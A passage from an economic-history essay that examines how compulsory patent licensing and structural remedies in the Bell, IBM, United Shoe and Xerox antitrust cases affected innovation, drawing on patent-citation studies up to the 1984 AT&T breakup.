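Watzinger and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2020, which again found a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that in this version citations to the two groups of patents diverge in 1956. The working paper had dated the change to 1955 and attributed it to early news of the settlement. The journal version values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, slightly more than the working paper did. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer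 and Watzinger, 2021) repeats the journal version's comparison without Bell's transistor patents, and its figures again imply an increase of about 17%.

General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and International Telephone and Telegraph gained nothing from the decree because they already shared patents with Bell. They accounted for 12% of all citations to Bell patents, and their citations did not rise. This is the best evidence against the possibility that some other event made Bell's technologies more popular at the same time. The decree's measured effect on citations also remains when citations connected with IBM, which accepted its own patent decree in 1956, are excluded.

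Bell kept inventing after the decree. Its citations of its own patents fell slightly, by less than a third of the increase in citations by other companies, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. This is weak evidence about how other companies would react to losing their patents. Bell's telephone rates paid for its research, so it depended much less on patent income than an ordinary technology company would.

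### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

The government had sued over telephone equipment, but licensing Bell's patents made no measurable difference in that field. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the citing patents by how likely manufacturers were to use them in telephone equipment. Almost all the extra citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Bell had useful patents in these fields because of its war work and basic research, and 58% of the patents it had to license were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

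Watzinger and colleagues attribute this result to foreclosure. A manufacturer could now copy a Bell switchboard without paying royalties, but Bell's operating companies, which owned 85% of the country's local telephone facilities, still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. AT&T's rules even prohibited the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In other industries Bell supplied technology but did not control the customers, so a licensee with a good product could sell it. Whether Nvidia controls the customers would likewise matter for any order to license CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips.

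The gap may have other explanations. Bell's own patenting in telephone technology showed no sign of slowing, which is evidence against the idea that the field offered less room for new ideas. The decree itself may have contributed to the gap, because Bell shifted more of its research into telecommunications once it could work only there, and this may have made it harder to challenge. Outside telecommunications, start-ups gained both free use of Bell's patents and a guarantee that Bell would not enter their markets, and the citation data cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

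A second test in the working paper gives a less stark result. It counts all new patent applications by other companies in narrow technology categories, whether or not they cite Bell. Applications rose by about 25% in categories where Bell had to license at least one patent, relative to similar categories where it did not. The increase was 1.4 applications a year in telecommunications categories and 2.7 elsewhere, so some invention in telephone equipment did pick up. But the overall increase began in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the decree, so the decree cannot explain all of it.

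### What citations leave out

Patent citations record only patented inventions, so they miss inventions that companies kept secret. If a small factory used a free Bell patent to make an existing product more cheaply, its customers benefited but no citation appeared. Citation data therefore cannot show whether the decree lowered prices or how many companies entered a market. Patent examiners also add some citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventor had used or even seen the earlier patent.

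Some inventors may also have built on Bell's patents before 1956 without citing them, for fear of a royalty demand. Free licences would have removed that fear and raised the citation count without any new inventions. The dollar figure is even less certain. It is calculated by assigning each citing patent the average value of patents in its field and assuming that nobody would have made the invention without the decree, so it is an upper limit.

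### The transistor licences

Bell began licensing the transistor, its most important invention, four years before the decree. Transistors switch or amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes do, but are much smaller and more reliable. Bell Labs announced the invention in 1948, and the government sued AT&T six months later. AT&T's managers were reluctant to charge high prices that would draw attention to the company's market power, so they offered licences to anyone on standard terms. Some engineers favoured licensing for a different reason. Jack Morton, who worked on the transistor at Bell Labs, argued that Bell would learn from other companies' improvements.

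In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended Bell's nine-day course on how to make transistors. They included Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on a single chip. Bell published the course material in volumes that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". After the course, over 30 companies each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties for a licence. Sony, then small and struggling, took a licence in 1953, and its 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units.

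Nagler and colleagues studied these licences with the same matching method. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to comparison patents, and much of the increase came from patents in other technology classes. The exact size of the increase is very uncertain, because only 72 transistor patents had suitable matches and the 2017 working paper, which defined the group more broadly, reported an increase of 52%. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that no other patent of the period was comparable to the transistor, and that some of the inventions might have been made later anyway.

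They therefore compared each transistor patent's citations from telecommunications with its citations from other fields, which required no matched patents. Only citations from other fields rose, which fits the foreclosure explanation. The rise also suggests that licensing could work without the ban on Bell entering other industries, since that ban did not yet exist.

Citations did not rise further in 1956, when the transistor patents became royalty-free. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and training mattered more than the royalty rate. But Bell had already cut the royalty from 5% to 2% in 1953, so the 1956 cut was small and does not show that a high royalty would have been harmless. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training. Follow-on inventions grew by the largest percentage at companies that sent people to the courses, but companies that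 had not attended produced most of the additional inventions.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the 1949 suit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". He believed it allowed the merchant chip industry, the companies that sell chips to other manufacturers, to start in the United States. He directly connected Bell's liberal licensing to the departure of researchers such as Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, who founded a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. The patent record supports Moore more on licensing than on the departures, because most of the additional inventions came from people who had never worked with Bell.

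## IBM, Xerox and United Shoe, 1952–1982

Free patents had done little for rival makers of telephone equipment because Bell still controlled their customers. In three other cases, the government also tried to loosen a manufacturer's hold on its customers. United Shoe Machinery, IBM and Xerox preferred leasing their machines to selling them, which let them control how customers used, repaired and replaced the equipment.

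### United Shoe and lease-only terms

A manufacturer that only leases its machines doesn't have to compete with used ones. If the rent also covers repairs, customers have no reason to hire independent mechanics. A customer with years left on a lease must keep paying for the old machine while trying out a rival's.

In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled that United Shoe had monopolized shoe machinery. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later summary, he found that United controlled the market, that its strength kept out some competition, and that this strength did not come solely from ability, research or economies of scale. The government wanted United split into three companies. Wyzanski refused and regulated its leases instead, partly because United made its machines at a single plant.

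The decree, as published by the U.S. Department of Justice, required United to offer for sale any type of machine that it offered for lease. It also barred United from making leasing substantially more attractive to a shoe factory than buying. The judge declared that leases with repair service included in the rent had helped United monopolize the market, and he made the company charge for service separately.

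The decree required both sides to report on January 1, 1965, about its effects. The government then asked the court to split United into two companies, while United wanted looser terms (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, 1967). Judge Wyzanski denied the government's request, relying on a 1932 precedent that allowed changes to a decree only on a clear showing of "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions.

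The Supreme Court reversed Judge Wyzanski in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968). It reasoned that the 1932 test protected decrees from defendants who wanted to escape them, but did not stop the government from seeking more relief when a decree had failed. Relief had to "break up or render impotent the monopoly power", so Wyzanski had to decide whether his order had done this and, if not, impose something stronger. The ruling gave later courts a way to start with conduct rules and move on to divestiture. That route can be slow. By 1968, United's customers had waited fifteen years to learn whether the first remedy was enough.

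### The 1956 IBM decree

IBM's decree came on January 25, 1956, one day after Bell's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) notes that the decree's drafters took much of it from the United Shoe order. The government had sued four years earlier over tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data on punched cards. It alleged that IBM owned about 90% of the tabulating machines in the country and would only lease them, for a single charge that covered rent, instruction and repairs. IBM could cancel the lease of a customer who experimented with a machine, and it forbade attachments without its consent.

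The text of the decree is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956). Its main terms were:

- **Sale as well as lease.** IBM had to offer its machines for sale on terms not substantially better for itself than its leases. For ten years it could not hold customers to leases of more than a year unless they could leave on three months' notice.
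- **Used machines.** Customers had 18 months in which to buy the machines they were renting. IBM could acquire used machines only as trade-ins or as credit against a customer's bill, and had to offer them to second-hand dealers.
- **Parts and support.** IBM had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repairers, train outside repairers for five years and supply manuals. It could not stop customers from altering its machines or attaching other devices, though leases could guard against changes that made maintenance much more expensive.
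- **Patents.** IBM had to license its existing patents in the field, and any it gained in the next five years, to all applicants at a reasonable royalty. Existing patents on punched cards and card-making machinery were free.
- **Service bureaus.** These businesses processed other companies' data for a fee. IBM had to move its own into a subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation, which could not use IBM's name or share its employees, and which got machines on the same terms as outside bureaus.
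- **Tying.** IBM could not make customers buy its cards, or make the sale or lease of one standard machine conditional on taking another.

The decree also limited IBM's prices by formula so that it could not undermine these duties by charging too much. If a new machine sold for $100,000, IBM could charge a customer at most $50,000 for a five-year-old one. If it later took such a machine in trade, it could charge a dealer at most $42,500 for it. In a dispute over a patent royalty, the applicant could use the invention while the court decided, so IBM lost the usual advantage of delay. IBM also had to prove that its price was reasonable.

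IBM at first wanted to keep computers out of the decree. The government insisted on including them because it feared that the decree would otherwise be "obsolete before it is operative". IBM's share of the computer market still rose from 56% in 1955 to 75% in 1956. Its popular 650 computer could read the punched cards that its tabulating customers already owned, so they could easily switch to it. The decree required IBM to share manufacturing drawings for tabulating equipment but not for computers.

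The decree did more for businesses that worked with IBM's machines. Reason's *IBM* (1974) counted over a hundred firms that did nothing but lease IBM computers. They bought the machines from IBM, spread the cost over a longer life than IBM did, and charged lower rents. Other companies made disk drives and similar equipment to plug into IBM's processors, using the manuals IBM had to supply to its customers. IBM still took about 70% of revenue from general-purpose computers in the late 1960s, by the government's estimate.

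### Separate prices for software

Computer makers in the 1960s usually included software and programming help in the price of the machine. On June 23, 1969, IBM began offering 17 programs for lease separately, a change known as unbundling. Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, credits antitrust pressure with this change and with much of the independent software industry that followed.

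The Justice Department had been preparing a new lawsuit against IBM since the late 1960s. According to Wu, IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, considered the single price for hardware and software a glaring violation and warned that IBM would lose if it had to defend it. The chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided in late 1968 to price software separately, hoping for a quick settlement. The department sued anyway in January 1969. Applied Data Research, an independent software company, also sued in April, as its executive Martin Goetz recalled in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013).

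The economists Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke argued in 1983 that IBM had mainly wanted to reduce the cost of supporting its customers. Watson's memoir is strong evidence against this, as is an interview that the Computer History Museum (1985) recorded with members of the task force that planned the change. One of them, Hugh Williams, agreed that the original motive was to ward off antitrust suits. The legal threat prompted the policy, but IBM's managers later came to see software as a business opportunity, which may explain why they kept it.

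It is less clear how much IBM's decision to unbundle helped the software industry. A few companies already sold packaged programs before 1969. IBM's System/360 line had given programmers a standard machine to write for, and cheaper minicomputers were attracting new customers. Growth was also slow. In 1987, American packaged software brought in $5.9 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for programming services. Unbundling probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway. IBM became the largest software supplier of the 1970s and 1980s, though it never dominated software as it did large computers.

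### The thirteen-year case

On January 17, 1969, the Justice Department filed its second major suit against IBM, this time seeking to break up the company. According to the department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), the suit alleged that IBM had protected its monopoly of general-purpose computers by including software in the hardware price and giving selective discounts to universities. IBM had also allegedly introduced "fighting machines", models with unusually low expected profits aimed at particular rivals, and announced products it did not expect to deliver on time so that customers would wait for them instead of buying from a competitor.

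The trial did not begin until May 1975. Judge David Edelstein, who had signed the 1956 decree, set few limits on testimony, and one government witness was on the stand for more than six months. The government's case filled 104,000 pages of transcript. Both parties had finished presenting evidence when William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, began reviewing the case in June 1981.

Baxter dropped the IBM case on January 8, 1982, the same day he announced the settlement that would break up the Bell System. He told reporters that IBM had gained its large share lawfully and that the evidence of unlawful acts to keep it was "very, very weak". In a memorandum quoted in the Second Circuit's *In Re International Business Machines Corporation* (1982), he wrote that even a victory at trial would probably not survive an appeal. He cited a 1979 ruling in favour of Kodak, which had made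 such cases harder to win. He also doubted that a court could find a suitable remedy.

He said IBM still had a very substantial market share and that one could argue it was a monopoly. But the industry had changed a great deal during the case. *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (Feder, 1982) reported that IBM's dominance had generally eroded since 1969, and the appeals court observed that many of the products in the case were commercially outdated. A breakup designed around the market of the 1960s would have come too late for most of the rivals it was meant to help.

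Edelstein suspected that the department had not acted in the public interest. He discovered that Baxter had once consulted for IBM in a private antitrust suit over similar issues, and he considered whether the dismissal needed review under the Tunney Act. The department's ethics office cleared Baxter. The appeals court then ordered Edelstein to stop, without ruling on the alleged conflict of interest. It held that the Act covers consent decrees but not a decision to drop a lawsuit, so the government can end a monopolization case without justifying the decision to a judge.

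Wu argues that the suit changed IBM's behaviour even though it produced no court order, because the company acted as if antitrust enforcers were watching it. Lawyers sat in on business decisions and stopped executives from discussing market share. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it left Microsoft free to supply other computer makers. This allowed Compaq and others to sell compatible machines.

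This argument is weaker than the one about unbundling. Bill Lowe, the first head of the personal computer team, said the team used outside parts because IBM's own development process would have taken four years. Wu accepts that speed was the main reason for the open design, but points out that an exclusive contract with Microsoft would not have taken longer. He thinks fear of antitrust trouble helps explain why IBM did not insist on one. But IBM may simply have misjudged the value of an operating system. The caution may also have made IBM a weaker competitor, which would have helped its rivals without necessarily helping customers.

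### The makers of plug-compatible equipment

Companies that made disk drives, tape drives and memory for IBM's processors depended on its interfaces, the connections and signals through which the parts of a computer communicate. When IBM changed an interface, their products might no longer work, and they had to pay for a redesign. They often could not begin until IBM shipped its new machine and released the specifications. By the time they caught up, part of the new machine's commercial life had passed. The government included this complaint in its case against IBM, and equipment makers had also filed their own suits.

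Telex, which made tape and disk drives, won about $260 million against IBM at trial in 1973. An appeals court overturned the award in 1975. It thought the trial judge had defined the market too narrowly by counting only equipment that plugged into IBM's processors, since manufacturers could adapt their products to other computers. It also regarded IBM's price cuts as ordinary competition, because IBM still made a profit at the lower prices.

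California Computer Products lost its appeal against IBM in 1979. The court held that even a monopolist may redesign a product to make it cheaper or better, and has no duty to help rival equipment makers survive. Moving memory or control circuits into the processor's cabinet often reduced costs or improved performance, so IBM had a good answer to the charge that it made such changes only to exclude rivals.

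Judges had reason to be cautious, because a rule that froze interfaces would have held back better computers. But courts that asked only whether a redesign improved a product did not have to weigh the improvement against the harm to competitors, so plaintiffs had little chance when the improvement was slight and the harm was great.

Control Data, a maker of very powerful computers, did better by settling. It had sued IBM in 1968, and in 1973 it agreed to drop the case in a deal that included buying the Service Bureau Corporation from IBM. It also gave IBM the large database of evidence that its lawyers had been sharing with the government, and IBM immediately destroyed it. The private suit led to the only sale of an IBM business in these cases, but the settlement somewhat weakened the government's own case.

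### Europe's interface undertaking and the end of the decree

The European Commission took up the interface complaint where the American courts had left it, and in August 1984 it suspended its case in return for a voluntary undertaking from IBM. According to *IBM to help others*, a newspaper report from that month, IBM would release interface information for new products in System/370, its line of large computers, within four months of announcing them. It would also publish technical details of its network architecture so that competitors could connect their systems to IBM networks.

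The timing improved on the 1956 decree, which required IBM to give competitors manuals but not to disclose anything before a product shipped. Since IBM usually announced machines well before delivery, rivals could start work earlier. IBM's chairman, John Opel, said the company would not have to make significant changes.

Early results support Opel. Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) reported that IBM had received no requests for further details of its newest large machines. Colin Overbury, the Commission official in charge of computer competition, conceded that the undertaking might not be "very useful" at that stage. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that both sides extended it in 1988 and called it an effective way to settle questions about connecting equipment. The undertaking may have kept some makers of compatible equipment in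 business, but it did not noticeably weaken IBM's position, and IBM remained the largest computer vendor in Europe. IBM had withdrawn from the undertaking by October 1995.

In June 1994 IBM also asked the court to end the 1956 decree, much of which had no expiry date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America, Plaintiff, vs. International Business Machines Corporation, Defendant* (1996) gives the timetable that followed. In January 1996 the court lifted the rules on service bureaus and on sales to used-machine dealers, and freed all of IBM's products from the decree except its AS/400 mid-range computers and its mainframes. In July the two sides agreed to end the remaining terms for the AS/400 by July 2, 2000, and for mainframes a year later.

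The U.S. Department of Justice interviewed more than 100 customers before it agreed to end the decree. Its *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* explains that competition around the AS/400 was generally healthy. IBM still had power over mainframe customers whose programs could not practically run on other machines, although that group was shrinking. Leasing, repair and compatible-equipment companies had also invested expecting the decree to continue. So forty years after a court ordered IBM to open its machines, some customers and competitors still needed the order, which had kept dependent businesses alive without freeing customers to leave IBM.

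### Xerox and its patents

Xerox was the only seller of plain-paper copiers throughout the 1960s, protected mainly by its patents. It held more than 2,000 and refused to license any of them (Mamrak, 2023). In 1971 it had about 95% of plain-paper copier revenue, according to LexPlug's *In the Matter of Xerox Corp*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Xerox with monopolization in 1972. It also objected to the company's leasing policy and its discounts for customers who took several machines.

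The case took three years. In a 1975 consent order, Xerox agreed to license all its copier patents. Gilbert (2019) describes nonexclusive licences under which a company could choose any three patents for free, and Xerox could charge only low royalties on further patents. Access to a few patents would not have been enough, because so many were in force that a competitor could hardly have designed a copier without infringing any.

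Mamrak tested whether the order led other firms to invent more. He divided patents into 2,210 narrow technology classes, 313 of which contained at least one patent that Xerox had to license. He then compared yearly US patent applications by companies other than Xerox in classes more and less exposed to the order within the same broader field. This removes the effect of anything that raised patenting across a whole field.

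Patent applications rose by about 160 a year, or 1.4%, more than they would have without the order. The percentage looks small partly because the patent classes cover much besides copiers. Japanese companies accounted for the increase, and they began to patent a wider range of ideas as they developed small desktop machines. According to ProMarket, Xerox's patenting fell only modestly. The comparison cannot fully rule out that Japanese copier research would have risen anyway.

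Compulsory licensing succeeded in the Xerox case, whereas the Bell decree brought no measurable gain in telephone equipment. According to CRA's *How Compulsory Licensing Shaped Innovation in the Xerox Case*, it succeeded because patents were the main barrier and the new competitors were ready to use the technology. Copier customers were also ordinary offices that could buy from anyone.

Xerox quickly lost market share after the order. According to a trade-site post by jim (2021), in *ANTITRUST*, it lost half its share, mostly to Japanese manufacturers such as Canon, Toshiba and Sharp. The figure is rough because the post does not include a method for measuring the market, but the decline is not in doubt. The licences were probably only part of the cause, because Japanese firms also competed with smaller machines that Xerox had been slow to offer. But they could not have sold those machines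 freely in the United States without access to Xerox's patents.

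## The Bell breakup and its aftermath, 1956–1996

Unlike Xerox's competitors, telephone equipment makers gained little from free patents, because Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and let subscribers attach almost nothing else to their lines. The FCC spent the next quarter-century trying to open the network with conduct rules. The Justice Department then tried a structural remedy, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies.

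### Equipment on the customer's premises

In December 1948, the makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that kept telephone conversations private, complained to the FCC about AT&T's ban on the device. The FCC heard final arguments in November 1951, took four more years to decide, and sided with AT&T.

A federal appeals court overturned that decision. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that the FCC had found no physical damage to the network. The cup muffled the speaker's voice, but so did a cupped hand, which AT&T allowed. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Bazelon also thought the procedure looked unfair, because AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the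 FCC's permission.

AT&T rewrote its tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the FCC, but still banned devices that linked its network to other systems. One of these was the Carterfone, which connected telephones to two-way radios. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device turned on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, although telephone companies warned customers that they could lose service for using one. He brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC.

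AT&T argued that it could not take responsibility for the network unless it controlled every part. It also feared that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Writing for the FCC, Johnson (1968) rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*. AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed, and suppliers would have to keep up. The FCC struck down the whole ban on outside devices, so makers of other harmless devices would not have to bring their own cases.

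AT&T's replacement tariff allowed outside equipment on new conditions. According to the FCC, any device that sent dialling signals, including the ordinary telephone, still had to come from the telephone company. Customers had to connect other equipment through a protective device from AT&T. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences thought some protection of this kind was necessary, but evidence at the later antitrust trial indicated that AT&T's version was over-engineered, overpriced and often late. AT&T also required the device for competitors' products but not for its own identical equipment.

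State regulators mostly took AT&T's side. History of Computer Communications recounts that in 1973 their national association and 17 state commissions reviewed 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed service. The FCC examined the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and equipment supplied by telephone companies. The FCC eventually replaced the protective device with certification, and AT&T could not prove at trial that this change had caused any harm.

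### Rival carriers and data services

Microwave radio could carry long-distance calls without wires strung across the country. In 1969 the FCC licensed a small company, MCI, to offer private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. A private line links fixed points, such as two offices of one company. To reach those offices, or to let their staff call anyone else in town, MCI needed connections from the local Bell company.

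Bell's local companies refused to provide important types of connection until the FCC specifically ordered them to in 1974. AT&T also tried to stop competitors from offering ordinary metered long-distance calls, but an appeals court allowed them in 1978. Harold Greene, the federal judge who later presided over the breakup, wrote in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (published in 1983) that it had taken the ten years from *Carterfone* to the 1978 ruling "to establish even the very principle of competition".

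AT&T argued in its defence that its rivals were "creamskimming". The FCC favoured nationally averaged rates, under which a call of a given distance cost the same on a busy route as on a quiet one. A newcomer could choose to serve only the busy routes, where each call was cheap to carry, and undercut the average price without being more efficient. This was a real problem, but Greene noted that no FCC rule directly prevented AT&T from charging different prices on different routes. The FCC had also clearly begun to promote competition by the mid-1970s, and he thought AT&T had to follow that policy even if an older one suited it better.

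Computers raised a similar problem when businesses used telephone lines to reach distant machines. It was unclear whether this was communication, which the FCC regulated, or data processing, which it did not. The FCC took up the question in its Computer Inquiries, the first of which ended in 1971 with a rule that telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary. AT&T could not sell data processing at all, because the 1956 decree confined the company to regulated communications.

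The FCC's second inquiry produced a framework in 1980 that separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services, which process or store what a customer sends. The FCC continued to regulate basic transmission but freed enhanced services and equipment on customers' premises from rate regulation. AT&T could now sell these services and equipment through a separate subsidiary. The Online Archive of California lists a September 1981 opinion in which a New Jersey judge interpreted the 1956 decree to permit this. A third inquiry, in 1986, began to replace separate subsidiaries with accounting and access rules.

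A separate subsidiary has its own books, so regulators can more easily see what it pays to use the network. But the parent company still profits if the subsidiary gets better service from the network than its rivals do. Greene rejected a similar proposal for AT&T's long-distance business because he did not think a separate subsidiary would prevent cross-subsidy.

### The 1974 case

On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Labs for monopolization. History of Computer Communications attributes the suit partly to staff who still resented the 1956 settlement. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* put the Bell companies' share at 82% of the country's telephones and about 90% of private-line revenue. Western Electric made $6.2 billion of its $7.0 billion in sales to the Bell System. The complaint came down to three charges:

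- Bell had obstructed competing carriers that needed to connect with its local networks.
- It had obstructed the connection of equipment that customers bought elsewhere.
- Its operating companies had bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, which shut out other manufacturers.

The U.S. Department of Justice wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which might then have to be split up, and to separate its long-distance department from some or all of the local companies. The department announced at the time that it was not challenging the local companies' exclusive franchises. It objected to how AT&T used the bottleneck those franchises created.

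Discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's evidence, stalled for more than thirty months. In September 1978 Greene ordered the parties to file increasingly specific statements of what they meant to prove. They then had to formally accept the undisputed facts, which reduced the case to 82 separate episodes. The trial opened in January 1981 and had only weeks left when the parties settled a year later. By comparison, the IBM trial lasted more than six years.

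### Baxter's theory

William Baxter dropped the IBM case but pursued AT&T because he thought regulation made the two cases different. A regulated monopolist, like the railway with a capped freight charge, has a reason to seek its profit in a neighbouring business where regulators control prices less closely.

A telephone company with a local monopoly can disadvantage its long-distance rivals through poor service, such as connecting them late or repairing their lines slowly. It can also shift costs between its businesses. Suppose its engineering department costs $10 million a year and divides its work equally between local and long-distance service. If the company assigns $8 million to local service, regulators will raise local rates to cover it. The long-distance business then bears only $2 million of engineering costs instead of $5 million, so the company can undercut an equally efficient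 competitor while local subscribers pay the difference.

Regulators can forbid both practices but have trouble detecting them. A connection may be late for legitimate technical reasons, and engineers can disagree about how to divide a shared cost. Two former heads of the FCC bureau in charge of AT&T testified that the agency had never been capable of enforcing the law against it. Baxter therefore wanted to put the regulated monopoly and the competitive businesses under different owners. A local company that sold neither long-distance calls nor equipment would gain nothing by favouring one supplier over another.

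This reasoning changed which part of the Bell System the government wanted to remove. Selling Western Electric, the main aim of the 1949 suit, would have left AT&T with both the local networks and a long-distance business to favour. However, separating businesses gives up whatever they gained by working together, and someone has to decide which activities are natural monopolies, though this changes with technology.

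The Defense Department opposed Baxter's effort to break up AT&T, as it had opposed a breakup in the 1950s. Greene's opinion notes that AT&T had prepared the defense secretary's letter on the subject at the time. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that Baxter withstood continuous pressure from the department and the Reagan administration, and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T's directors authorised negotiations at the end of 1981. The eventual decree partly addressed the military's concern by requiring the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

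### The 1982 decree

The parties announced their settlement on January 8, 1982. They tried to file it in New Jersey as a modification of the 1956 decree, which would have avoided review under the Tunney Act. Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous", took control of both cases and received more than 600 public comments. He never ruled on whether AT&T had broken the law, but he had heard nearly all the evidence and thought several of the charges might be well founded.

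The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) contains the final terms:

- **Divestiture.** AT&T had to give up the local business of its 22 operating companies by distributing shares in them to its own shareholders. It kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The decree left the number of new companies open, and the reorganisation produced seven regional ones, soon known as the Baby Bells.
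- **Equal access.** The local companies had to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal in "type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. They also could not discriminate in buying equipment, setting technical standards or planning the network.
- **Closed lines of business.** The regional companies could not sell long-distance calls or information services, manufacture equipment, or offer most other products outside the regulated local monopoly. A company could escape a ban by showing "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

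In exchange, AT&T was released from the 1956 decree, so it could enter the computer business and no longer had to license its patents. Greene required changes before he approved the deal. The local companies kept the profitable Yellow Pages and could sell telephones, though not make them. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years, because he feared that it would delay competitors' news and data.

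Greene also said he preferred divestiture to an injunction because AT&T had tended to move from one exclusionary practice to another as regulators blocked each one. An injunction would therefore have to be detailed and very broad, and enforcing it would require a permanent staff, in effect a second FCC inside the court. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984.

### What happened to innovation

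The regional companies quickly began buying equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric supplied 92% of the Bell companies' telecommunications equipment in 1982 and 58% in 1986, according to figures that Watzinger and Schnitzer take from earlier research. The number of companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

To test whether opening the market produced new technology, Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents by inventors living in the United States. They treated a narrow technology group as exposed to the breakup if Bell had obtained at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 exposed groups with 6,144 groups from the same 75 broader technology subclasses. They measured the change in patenting from 1981 and subtracted the change in the comparison groups from the change in the exposed groups. The study of the 1956 decree used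 the same method, called difference-in-differences.

Patenting in the exposed and comparison groups moved in parallel from 1970 until 1982, when the parties announced the settlement. Between 1982 and 1990, the exposed groups produced 19.0% more patents a year than expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval: 7.0% to 31.1%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of patents by US inventors.

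The gain came from companies outside the Bell System. Firms that had patented before 1981 accounted for 63% of it, mostly in the same technology subclasses, and newcomers accounted for the rest. Inventors also explored more approaches, as the number of narrow technology categories with at least one patent in a given year rose by 7.0% relative to the comparison groups.

Bell had no natural comparison group, so Watzinger and Schnitzer built one from companies whose combined patent counts had tracked Bell's before 1982. The mixture was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this "synthetic Bell", a shortfall equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But their patents among the most-cited 10% in their field increased by about 16 a year, from an earlier average of 42.5. The method may exaggerate Bell's overall decline, because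 IBM's own antitrust case ended on the day of the Bell settlement, which may have freed IBM to patent more.

Schnitzer and Watzinger suggest in their shorter account of the research that Bell held back products that threatened its existing revenue. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it from the public for fear that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. Schnitzer and Watzinger also point out that Finns could buy mobile telephones two years before Americans. This is weaker evidence against Bell, since the FCC had taken many years to allocate radio frequencies for the service.

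#### How far to trust the estimate

A patent shows that someone disclosed a new invention, but not that it reached a customer or was worth much. Companies may also have patented more in the 1980s simply because patents had become more useful. Congress created a specialised patent appeals court in 1982, which may have encouraged filing, and a more competitive telephone market gave firms more reason to protect their ideas. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore checked research spending at 78 companies outside the Bell System. In telecommunications, it rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, relative to other electronics and communications firms, so companies were spending more on research as well as filing more patents.

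Other events could still have favoured telecommunications in particular. Software became easier to patent in 1981, and the second Computer Inquiry had just freed data services from much of their regulation. When Watzinger and Schnitzer leave out software and data patents, the increase is still 16.1%. They also get similar results when they identify telephone technologies from foreign manufacturers' patents instead of Bell's. These checks make it unlikely that the computer boom explains the whole increase, although its exact size is uncertain.

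The study cannot separate the effects of divestiture, equal access, the bans on the local companies and the end of AT&T's duty to license patents, because they all came in the same settlement. It also provides little evidence about who gained. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, partly because foreign manufacturers could by then sell to the former Bell companies.

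Watzinger and Schnitzer looked for the same pattern after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Standard had used its control of pipelines and its contracts with railways to exclude other refiners, much as Bell used its local exchanges. Patents in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% relative to similar technologies, with an interval from 5.3% to 24.6%. The two results support each other, but the Standard Oil result is less certain. Early patent records rarely name the owner, so the study identified oil technologies from patents filed between 1931 and 1940, which may have favoured fields that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

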